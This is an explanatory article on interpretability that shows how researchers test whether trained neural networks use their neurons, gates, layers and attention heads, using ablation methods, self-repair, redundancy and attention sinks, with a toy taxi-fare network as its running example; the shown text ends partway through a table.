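# When trained networks leave most of their architectural machinery unused

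## What an architecture makes available, and four ways a part can go unused

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People design the form of the function, and a computer then repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. These networks recognise images, translate, and write text and program code. Over the decades, people have added many mechanisms to their designs, including units that switch on and off, memories, filters, and tall stacks of layers. But a trained network may not rely on every mechanism in its design. How much do trained networks rely on these mechanisms, and how could anyone find out?

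### Architecture and trained network

The word "network" covers two things. The architecture is the wiring that the designers choose: which quantities feed into which others, and through what kind of formula, with the weights left blank. A trained network is the same wiring with one particular set of weights filled in. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes for beginners, likens this to ordinary curve fitting. To put a curve through some data points, one first picks a form, for instance the cubic

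$$y = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2 + \theta_3 x^3,$$

and then looks for the values of $\theta$ that bring the curve closest to the points. The blank cubic corresponds to the architecture and the fitted curve to the trained network.

Now suppose the points lie on a straight line. The best fit has $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ at zero, or near it if the points are a little noisy. The fitted curve has no bends even though the form allows them, which we can learn only by looking at the fitted values of those two numbers. A large language model has billions of unlabelled weights, and the effect of each depends on the others, so finding out whether it uses what its architecture allows takes experiments.

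Mathematically, an architecture is a family of functions, and each setting $w$ of the weights determines one function $f_w$ (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*). Training moves through this family in small steps. At each step, gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Which function training reaches is a separate question from the architecture's expressivity, the set of functions it could compute with some choice of weights.

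### Six mechanisms and their formulas

The smallest part is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$\text{output} = f(w \cdot x + b).$$

A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max(0, z)$. It returns positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU neuron can be off for some inputs and on for others. Many neurons side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Hanada multiplies out a two-layer network without the kink in $f$ and gets a single layer, so in that case the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything that one layer couldn't.

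Attention heads belong to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer treats a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each. A head moves information between positions in the text. For position $t$ it computes one attention weight $\alpha_{tt'}$ for every position $t'$ that it may draw on, and uses them to mix the "value" vectors $v_{t'}$ found there:

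$$o_t = \sum_{t'} \alpha_{tt'} v_{t'}, \qquad \alpha_{tt'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'})}{\sum_{t''} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{t''})}.$$

The query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$ are each the token's vector multiplied by a learned matrix. (Real models also divide the products $q \cdot k$ by a fixed number.) The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head always attends to something. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that a head's output can still be close to zero if the value vectors it attends to are close to zero. Designers choose how many heads a model has, but not what each head will do.

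A transformer layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a block of ordinary neurons. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ is the output of the attention heads and $m_l$ that of the neurons. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Because layers add to the stream and do not replace it, a layer whose output is zero does no damage: the vector simply travels on as it was.

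A gate is a learned multiplier that controls how much of a signal passes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write it as

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(xW).$$

Here $y$ is the signal, $x$ is the input from which the network computes the multipliers, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A multiplier near 0 blocks its part of the signal, and one near 1 lets it through.

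Recurrence means feeding a network's internal state from one step back in at the next. For a text, with $e_t$ as the vector of the token at step $t$, the simplest version is

$$h_t = f(W_h h_{t-1} + W_e e_t + b).$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ stays the same size however long the text is, so everything the network carries forward has to fit into it. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 design, combines recurrence with gates. Its memory follows the rule $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, where $f_t$ is now a "forget gate" that scales the old content and $i_t$ is an "input gate" that scales the proposed new content $\tilde{c}_t$.

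A looped model also reuses its weights, but in depth. Recurrence in the earlier sense moves along the text one token at a time. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times in succession to the whole set of token vectors. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, give the rule as

$$h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1,$$

with the same weights $\theta$ on every pass. A block of $L$ layers run $R$ times gives $RL$ layers' worth of computing from $L$ layers' worth of weights. That product counts the layers that ran, whether or not the later passes changed anything.

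Each of these formulas has settings at which the mechanism goes unused. With $W_h = 0$, the recurrent state keeps nothing from the previous step. With $W = 0$, the gate's multiplier is $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for every input, so it halves whatever comes through and selects nothing. A head whose value matrix is zero adds zero, and a loop in which every layer adds zero returns its input unchanged on each pass. Exact cases like these are rare. For networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), Farrugia-Roberts notes that the settings at which some neuron is exactly dispensable have measure zero, so randomly drawn weights would practically never hit one. But training does not draw weights at random, and a network can also come close to such a setting without reaching it.

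### Four cases that look alike

A component is any separable part of a network, such as a neuron, a head, a gate, a layer, a recurrent state or a whole branch. A component is unused if removing its input-dependent behaviour barely changes performance on the inputs tested. The usual check is ablation, which replaces the component's output with a value that carries no information about the input, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) requires. Four different situations can pass for "unused", and a toy network can show all four.

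Imagine a network that computes taxi fares. The true tariff is £3 to start, £2 per kilometre, a further £1 for each kilometre beyond 30, and £2 extra at night. Training has produced this formula, with $x$ for the distance and $p$ for the number of passengers:

$$\text{fare} = 2\max(0, x) + \max(0,\, 0 \cdot x + 3) + 0.001\max(0, p) + \max(0,\, x - 30) + 2\,\Theta(n_1 + n_2 - 0.5).$$

The step function $\Theta$ is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Two other neurons supply $n_1$ and $n_2$. The first takes input from a clock and the second from a light sensor, and both output 1 at night and 0 by day.

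The passenger neuron is the case of near-zero output. Four passengers raise the fare by only 0.4 of a penny, which is lost in rounding, so the neuron could be deleted. Whether its output counts as near zero depends on where one measures it, because the neuron's own value is 4 but only 0.004 reaches the sum after the outgoing weight of 0.001. It also depends on what comes next, since the same small amount could change the result if it fed a later neuron right at its threshold.

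The second term is constant. That neuron gives zero weight to the distance and outputs 3 on every trip, so it carries no information about the trip and has no input-dependent behaviour to remove. Delete it, though, and every fare comes out £3 short. The network needs the constant and has no need of a neuron to compute it. Farrugia-Roberts shows the exact repair for networks of the form

$$f_w(x) = d + \sum_i a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i),$$

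where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. If $a_i = 0$, neuron $i$ contributes nothing and can simply go. If $b_i = 0$, it contributes the fixed amount $a_i \tanh(c_i)$, and it can go once someone has added that amount to the output bias $d$. A person who set the £3 neuron to zero and watched the fares go wrong might conclude that it was doing important computation.

The two night neurons are redundant, since the signal from either one is enough to trigger the surcharge. Without $n_1$, the sum at night is still 1, which is above 0.5, so the surcharge stays. The same holds without $n_2$. Without both, every night fare is £2 short. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination, where several causes are present and each would suffice. Methods that remove one cause at a time systematically miss such causes.

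Removing a neuron does not by itself show whether it duplicates another. Suppose the network had two identical distance neurons, each with outgoing weight 1, instead of one with weight 2. Removing one would cause a noticeable error of £1 per kilometre. One of the two is still unnecessary, because the other can replace both if its outgoing weight is raised to 2. Farrugia-Roberts calls this merging.

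The remaining neuron, $\max(0, x - 30)$, is for long trips. Suppose the test data are a month of journeys within one town, none longer than 12 kilometres. The neuron outputs exactly zero on all of them, and those records give no way to distinguish it from one that could never fire. But on a 50-kilometre trip to an airport, it adds £20, so it was dormant only on the inputs tested. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) introduced the contrast between "active" and "dormant" heads, and uses "dormant" in this sense because a head can be irrelevant in some contexts and important in others.

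*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) calls two networks locally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. The fare network is locally equivalent to a copy without the long-trip neuron on trips of up to 30 kilometres, but their outputs differ on longer trips. For small ReLU networks, Serra and colleagues can compute the largest sum that a neuron could reach within a bounded range of inputs. A negative maximum proves that the neuron is off throughout that range, which no sample of inputs can prove, however large.

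Authors do not always use different terms for these cases. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) calls any hidden neuron "redundant" if a smaller equivalent network could do without it, and explains the word as making no contribution to the prediction. But the neurons it lists as redundant include matching pairs, in which both members may well contribute. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call some heads "inactive" and acknowledge that the number of these depends on how the word is defined.

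The number of unused neurons in the fare network depends on the test and the records used. The network has seven neurons, including two for night. On the town records, four of them can each be set to zero alone without changing the fares. These are the passenger neuron, the long-trip neuron and both night neurons. The count rises to five if the £3 neuron can be replaced by a constant. It returns to four if all the counted neurons must be removed at once, because one of the night neurons must then stay. Adding the airport trips to the records reduces it to three.

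## How to test whether a trained network uses a part

When a network is too large to read from its formula, researchers run it on a set of inputs with and without a component and compare the results. Li and Janson write the comparison as

$$\Delta = P(\text{ablated network}) - P(\text{intact network}),$$

where $P$ is a loss, a number that goes up as the outputs get worse. A $\Delta$ near zero suggests that the network does not depend on the component for those inputs.

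The result depends on what $P$ compares the outputs with. Li and Janson measure how far the outputs move from those of the intact network. The common alternative is to score the outputs against the correct answers, which can hide a change. If removing a head turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although the head affected 100 answers.

### Reading activations

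The test that takes the least compute is to record a component's output on a sample of inputs, without disabling anything, and compute summary statistics. The norm is the length of the output vector. The variance measures how much the output changes from input to input, and the entropy of an attention head measures how widely it spreads its attention. A tiny norm suggests that the output is near zero, and a tiny variance suggests that it is constant. A neuron that reads zero on the whole sample may be dormant, or it may never fire on any input. Redundancy is harder to detect because identical readings do not prove it, as the pair of distance neurons showed.

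The choice of statistic also affects which heads look unused. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues computed 12 scores for the heads of one model and used each score to flag about a tenth of them. Even the two most similar lists had an overlap of only 0.58 (heads on both lists divided by heads on either). They therefore treated the flagged heads as candidates and tested whether zeroing them reduced accuracy less than zeroing randomly chosen heads.

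*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an activation that could be called either the most variable in its layer or nearly constant. An activation is any single number that a network computes on the way to its output. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, a typical activation has a size of about 0.2, but up to four are in the hundreds or thousands. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. That is hundreds of times the standard deviation of a typical activation, but only 6% of this activation's own average.

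### Zero, the mean and the best constant

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero on every input. When Sun and colleagues did this to the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, became infinite. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

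They then set the massive activations to their averages instead. Accuracy was 68.94%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. So the model relies on these activations being present but makes almost no use of their variation, as with the £3 neuron in the fare network.

Mean ablation, which replaces an output with its average over some reference data, is therefore the better test for constants. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and repeats its zero-ablation experiments with means as a check. It helps to take the average from different data than the test uses. Sun and colleagues did this, as did *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) when it repeated their tests to check whether suppressing massive activations always does harm.

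But the average can also be a bad choice. Suppose 60% of the taxi trips are at night, so the clock neuron's average output is 0.6. If we fix its output at 0.6, the two night signals add up to 0.6 on a day trip, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so every day passenger pays the night surcharge. Zeroing the same neuron doesn't change any fares.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, and it accounts for all the damage in the clock example, because the light sensor still supplies what the clock neuron knew. To keep spoofing low, they propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that hurts least:

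$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(f(x; a),\, f(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the intact network's output on input $x$, $f(x;a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds $a^*$. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than $a^*$, because even a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture's average loss cannot be lower than that of its best constant. For the £3 neuron the best constant is 3, and for the clock neuron any constant from 0 to 0.5 leaves all fares correct.

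Li and Janson compared these methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. By their reasoning, nearly 90% of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing.

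### Values from another input

Resample ablation replaces a component's output on the original input with its output on a second, randomly chosen input. The replacement is a value the component really produces, but it is unrelated to the current input. If the component's output is the same on every input, the replacement changes nothing.

Some researchers pair each input with a nearly identical one, such as the same sentence with different names, and replace the component's value on the first with its value on the second. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the new value still carries the content the two inputs share, which is most of it. If the output doesn't change, the component was not needed for the names, though it may matter for the rest of the sentence.

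The fare network shows how the replacements differ. The entries below are for town trips, 60% of them at night.

| Neuron | Recorded output | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Swapped with a random trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Tiny after its outgoing weight | Under half a penny | Under half a penny | Under half a penny |
| Constant £3 | Always 3 | Every fare £3 short | No change | No change |
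| Clock | 0 or 1 | No change | Day fares £2 too high | About 60% of day fares £2 too high |
| Trips over 30 km | Always 0 | No change | No change | No change |

On town trips, none of the three replacements reveals the dormant long-trip neuron.

A pasted value can be normal on its own but abnormal in combination with the values around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two activations, taken together as a point, always lie within a distance $r$ of some centre. Relative to that centre, one input gives the point $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Pasting the second coordinate of the second point into the first gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The later layers may never have received such a combination in training. Grant and colleagues also tried three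 common intervention methods on real models, and each produced activations outside the natural range.

Such a departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a normally inactive pathway, because the output then reflects a computation that the intact network does not perform. Their examples are small artificial networks and don't show how common this is in language models.

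### Retraining without the part

All the tests so far keep the remaining weights fixed, so they measure whether one particular trained network depends on a component. To find out whether the architecture needs the component, researchers delete it from the design, train a new network on the same data with the same amount of compute, and compare the final losses. This comparison cannot show which of the four cases held in the original network, because the new one may divide up the work differently.

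The two questions can have opposite answers. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, studied positional embeddings, which give transformers information about word order. Most current language models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the attention weight can depend on the distance between two tokens. A transformer can also get position information without these rotations, because each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

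Gelberg and colleagues trained one transformer with the rotations for 16,000 steps and another without them for equally long. The second did worse throughout. A third, trained with the rotations for 14,000 steps and without them for the last 2,000, caught up with the first. So the rotations helped training, but the trained network could do without them after a short adjustment. Their explanation is that attention patterns based on position develop slowly at the start of training if nothing marks position explicitly. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports removing the rotations from a model with 120 billion weights, where the loss rose by about 0.12 nats (a unit of prediction error) and quickly recovered. The adjustment phase changes the other weights, so this procedure lies between ablation and retraining and measures how easily the rest of the network can take over.

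Massive activations are the reverse case. A finished model breaks down without them, but they never formed when Sun and colleagues trained models whose attention had extra keys and values to serve as constants. The network needs a source of constants, but the architecture can provide one in place of massive activations.

### Small differences over many steps

In a recurrent network, a component acts again at every step, so testing it over a single step can mislead. Suppose a memory update multiplies a stored value of 10 by a gate that varies between 0.97 and 0.99. After one step the value is between 9.7 and 9.9. Fixing the gate at its mean of 0.98 gives 9.8, which is off by at most 0.1, while setting the gate to zero erases the value. A gate that was really constant would also show little harm from mean ablation and severe harm from zero ablation, so a researcher who looked at only one step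 would conclude that a constant could replace this gate.

Over 100 steps, the share of the value that survives is

$$0.97^{100} \approx 5\%, \qquad 0.98^{100} \approx 13\%, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

A gate that stays at 0.99 for one kind of content and 0.97 for another retains almost eight times as much of the first after 100 steps. Fixing the gate at 0.98 removes that difference.

Whether this happens depends on how long the deviations last. If the gate alternates between 0.97 and 0.99, $(0.97 \times 0.99)^{50}$, or about 13%, survives after 100 steps, the same as with a constant 0.98. The gate's variance is the same whether it alternates or spends half its time at each value in long stretches. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher can hold the gate at 0.98 for 1, 10 and then 100 steps and measure the output at the end. The constant has to be an average over many texts, because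 a separate average for each text would preserve lasting differences between texts.

Windowed ablation applies this idea to recurrent networks more generally. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* disables neurons only during a chosen stretch of time steps. It also uses the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one to estimate which neurons influence which at each step. After checking the method on tasks with known mechanisms, the paper applies it to a network that must store a value and respond to changes of context. During a change of context, the neurons that held the memory kept their connections while a separate gating circuit reorganised, a difference that averaging over the whole run would have hidden. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* extends the method to networks trained on data about animals'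 visual behaviour and again finds effects confined to particular times.

The replacement can also preserve part of what a channel does. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They erased a memory channel's previous value and recomputed the channel from the observation alone, so it still responded to the board but carried no long-term plan. Doing this to the 59 channels that seemed to hold plans cut the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the gap.

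In looped models, ablating for too few passes can produce a false negative. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. Each pass tended to rebuild content that they had removed in an earlier one, so they had to keep removing it through all the remaining passes. The number of directions they removed also mattered. In one of their ablations, removing a single direction from the activations had no effect, but removing ten did.

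### When other parts make up for the loss

An ablation can also leave the output nearly intact because later components compensate for it, an effect usually called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own addition to the residual stream raises the score (the logit) of the predicted token. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that score once later layers have responded. In a model with 7 billion weights, on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation may also disrupt later layers.

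Ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. It also made some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the leading token's score, lower it less. In the middle of the network, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts during training and that had earlier been suggested as their source.

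Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Possibly 30% of it comes from the way transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before reading it. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

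*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many apparent backups were already at work before anything was removed. For example, if a component adds 5 to the score and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 times whatever that component writes, the score is $5 - 2 = 3$. With the component removed, the neuron subtracts nothing and the score is 0. The score has fallen by 3 although the component's direct effect was 5, and the formula above counts the difference of 2 as self-repair, even though the neuron followed the same rule before and after. The paper calls such a neuron a counterweight.

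They tested this by turning a signal down gradually. The models had to judge statements true or false, and a dose $\lambda$ set how much of the true-or-false signal remained in one or two key neurons. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal was intact, at 0 it was gone, and at −1 it was reversed. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump, whereas a counterweight should give a straight line:

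$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda, \qquad \gamma < 0.$$

Here $E$ is the later component's contribution to the verdict, and "own" is the part that does not depend on the key neurons. Of the 81 later directions tested across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. But most of the evidence comes from one task with one-word answers, and the researchers chose directions whose weights clearly related to truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

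The dose also puts zero, mean and resample ablation on one scale. Each applies a value of $\lambda$ that depends on the data and varies from input to input, so two studies that "remove" the same component may disturb it by very different amounts.

### Removing parts one at a time and together

Removing a backup along with the component it covers for exposes the backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small on the task with two names, where three heads are known to write the correct name. In the intact model, the correct name leads the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

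To find backups that nobody has yet identified, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the main set $S$ present and with it removed:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present}).$$

An irrelevant head has little effect in both measurements, while a backup has a larger effect in the second. They also prove that the first measurement may not be enough, by constructing an irrelevant component and a perfectly dormant backup that look identical in the intact network. Their ranking recovered the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. The method requires a researcher to supply the main set first. "Dormant" may be the wrong word for some backups, since Ahmad and colleagues found seven heads in the same circuit that fit their counterweight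 rule.

A joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated internal features of a model for cell biology. Pairs had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and triples from the same biological pathway had 0.59 times. The paper interprets this as redundancy. But the night neurons, which are redundant in the sense used here, show the opposite pattern, since each has no effect alone and together they have an effect of £2. One would expect a joint effect below the sum from two links in a chain, because breaking either one already causes most of the damage.

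*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts such arrangements into logical gates. In an OR gate either input is enough, as with the night neurons. In an AND gate both are necessary, and in an ADDER their contributions add up. A researcher can break parts of an intact run or restore parts of a corrupted one. Breaking one input of an OR gate changes nothing, but restoring one brings the output back. The reverse holds for an AND gate, and both procedures detect an ADDER. A study that uses only one procedure will therefore miss a class of dependence, however many components it covers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about weight ablations. These measure a different quantity from activation swaps, so a negative ablation result is not by itself evidence that a component is unimportant.

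Even removing every suspected part at once can miss parts the network uses. If one part adds 5 and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, though neither is idle. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a piece of a weight matrix is fully unimportant on an input only if scaling it down by any amount, alone or along with other unimportant pieces, leaves the output the same. Scaling the first of the two parts to 80% and the second to 30% gives $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$ instead of 0, which shows that they aren't both unimportant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) draws some of these scaling factors at random and finds others by searching for the combination that damages the output most.

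### Losses that an easy benchmark hides

An ablation study can detect only the losses that its tests measure. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers from language models. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on school mathematics problems and programming tasks, but scores for summarizing news articles remained largely stable. Multiple-choice scores are also known to be fairly robust to layer removal.

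One possible reason is that small errors compound over many steps. Suppose an ablation lowers the chance of getting a single step right from 99.5% to 98%. On one-step questions, accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points. On a problem with 50 steps, all of which must be right, the success rate falls from 78% to 36%.

The effect of removing a part can depend on the kind of task as well as its length. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the hidden reasoning steps from a model called Coconut. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task about paths through a graph, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic.

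A model can fail a harder test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed single heads from one layer of the model Qwen3-8B and had it write out solutions to school mathematics problems. Removing any one of a few heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little effect. The paper takes this as evidence of specialised "reasoning heads".

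*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) gives reason for caution about such results. Removing one conspicuous head from a model with 7 billion weights cut accuracy on the same kind of problem from 68.8% to 1.4%. But one of three early heads chosen at random for comparison also lowered accuracy by 45 points when removed alone. The model may also have stopped writing answers in a form the scoring program could read, in which case even sound reasoning would be marked wrong. The paper draws no conclusion from its result and recommends a comparison with 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers.

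### A short protocol

1. Name the component, the inputs and the score. Decide before the experiment how large a change still counts as "little".
2. Record the component's output at the point where it enters the next computation. Note its size, its mean, and its variance across inputs and over time.
3. Replace the output with its mean, taken from separate data, and then with zero. If only zero does harm, the component is probably a constant. If neither does harm, its output may be near zero, or it may be redundant or dormant. If the mean does harm, try the best constant and a swap before concluding that the network uses the variation.
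4. Do the same to 10 to 20 random components of the same kind and at a similar depth. Count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
5. If little changed, look for backups. Remove the likeliest substitutes as well, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the single ones.
6. Widen the inputs to include long texts, problems with many steps and rare cases. In a recurrent or looped network, hold the replacement for longer and longer windows.
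7. If the question is whether the architecture needs the component, train without it, using the same budget and several runs.
8. Report the replacement value, the inputs and the length of the window along with the result.

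## Attention heads that add almost nothing

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. All 1,024 heads run on every token, even when most of them are not useful for that token. A head that is not useful can output a vector close to zero.

### How a head switches off

Softmax, the formula that produces the attention weights, makes them add up to 1, so a head that adds almost nothing usually puts nearly all its attention on a token whose value vector is near zero. An "attention sink" is a token that draws a large share of attention from many positions despite carrying little meaning. It is usually the first token, which in many models marks the start of the text.

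Take a head that can draw on 100 tokens. Suppose the first token's key gives a product of 10 with the current query, and the other 99 keys give 0. The first token's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 99} \approx 0.9955,$$

which leaves 0.0045 for all the others together. If the first token's value vector has length 0.02 and no other is longer than 1, the length of the output is at most

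$$0.9955 \times 0.02 + 0.0045 \times 1 \approx 0.024.$$

This head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. If one of the 99 tokens is replaced with one whose key gives a product of 15, the new token gets 99.3% of the attention, and the head outputs nearly all of that token's value. The head's weights are the same in both cases.

A strong sink cannot switch a head off unless its value is small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if the sink gets at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the attention and the output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

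$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. With 99% of the attention on the sink, a longest value of 1 and an output no longer than 0.01, the sink's value can be at most about 0.02 long. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel anything larger.

The first token is the only one that every position can attend to, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key can still score highly because the product of a query and a key also depends on the angle between them, and the first token's key lies at a small angle to the queries.

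A head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B is active at some tokens and adds little at others. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compare it to an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start marker. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the start marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest.

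Guo and colleagues, in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, watched this arrangement form in a one-layer transformer trained to predict the next character in a string. The next character usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters it was a copy of the character before the trigger. The neurons learned the ordinary continuations and the head learned to copy. After any other character, anything the head added made the prediction worse, so training shifted the head's attention towards the start marker, whose value was small. The more attention the marker received, the further training shrank its value. OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published intermediate versions, shows the same two trends together between training steps 10,000 and 100,000.

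This loop depends on softmax. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a ReLU, which allows all the attention weights to be zero, the small transformer learned both parts of the task and no sink formed. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for a task where the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on the start marker at every position without a trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must form a sink at one or more of those positions.

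### How many heads a model can lose

Work on machine translation first suggested that transformers have more attention heads than they need. According to Sandoval-Segura et al., Michel et al. and Voita et al. showed in 2019 that researchers could remove heads with only minor losses in performance. This pruning removes the same heads for every input.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead chose which heads to disable separately for each input. They tested 14 models from three families (Llama, OLMo and Qwen) on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each question, they scored every head, set the outputs of heads with scores beyond a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer. Six of the 12 scores they used measure the weight on the first token, the spread of the attention, or the length of values or outputs. The other six divide each of these by its average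 over the heads in the same layer.

The score that worked best for most models was the layer-normalised output norm. For head $i$ in a layer of $H$ heads, on a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$s_i = \frac{n_i}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} n_j}, \qquad n_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big\|o_t^{(i)}\big\|,$$

where $o_t^{(i)}$ is the head's output at token $t$. If four heads have average output lengths of 2.0, 2.2, 1.7 and 0.1, the layer average is 1.5 and the last head scores 0.07. A threshold of 0.1 would flag it. The division matters because typical lengths vary so much between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 can be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

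The table gives the average share of heads that the models could lose while staying within 1% of their original accuracy. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Heads chosen by weight on the first token | Heads chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
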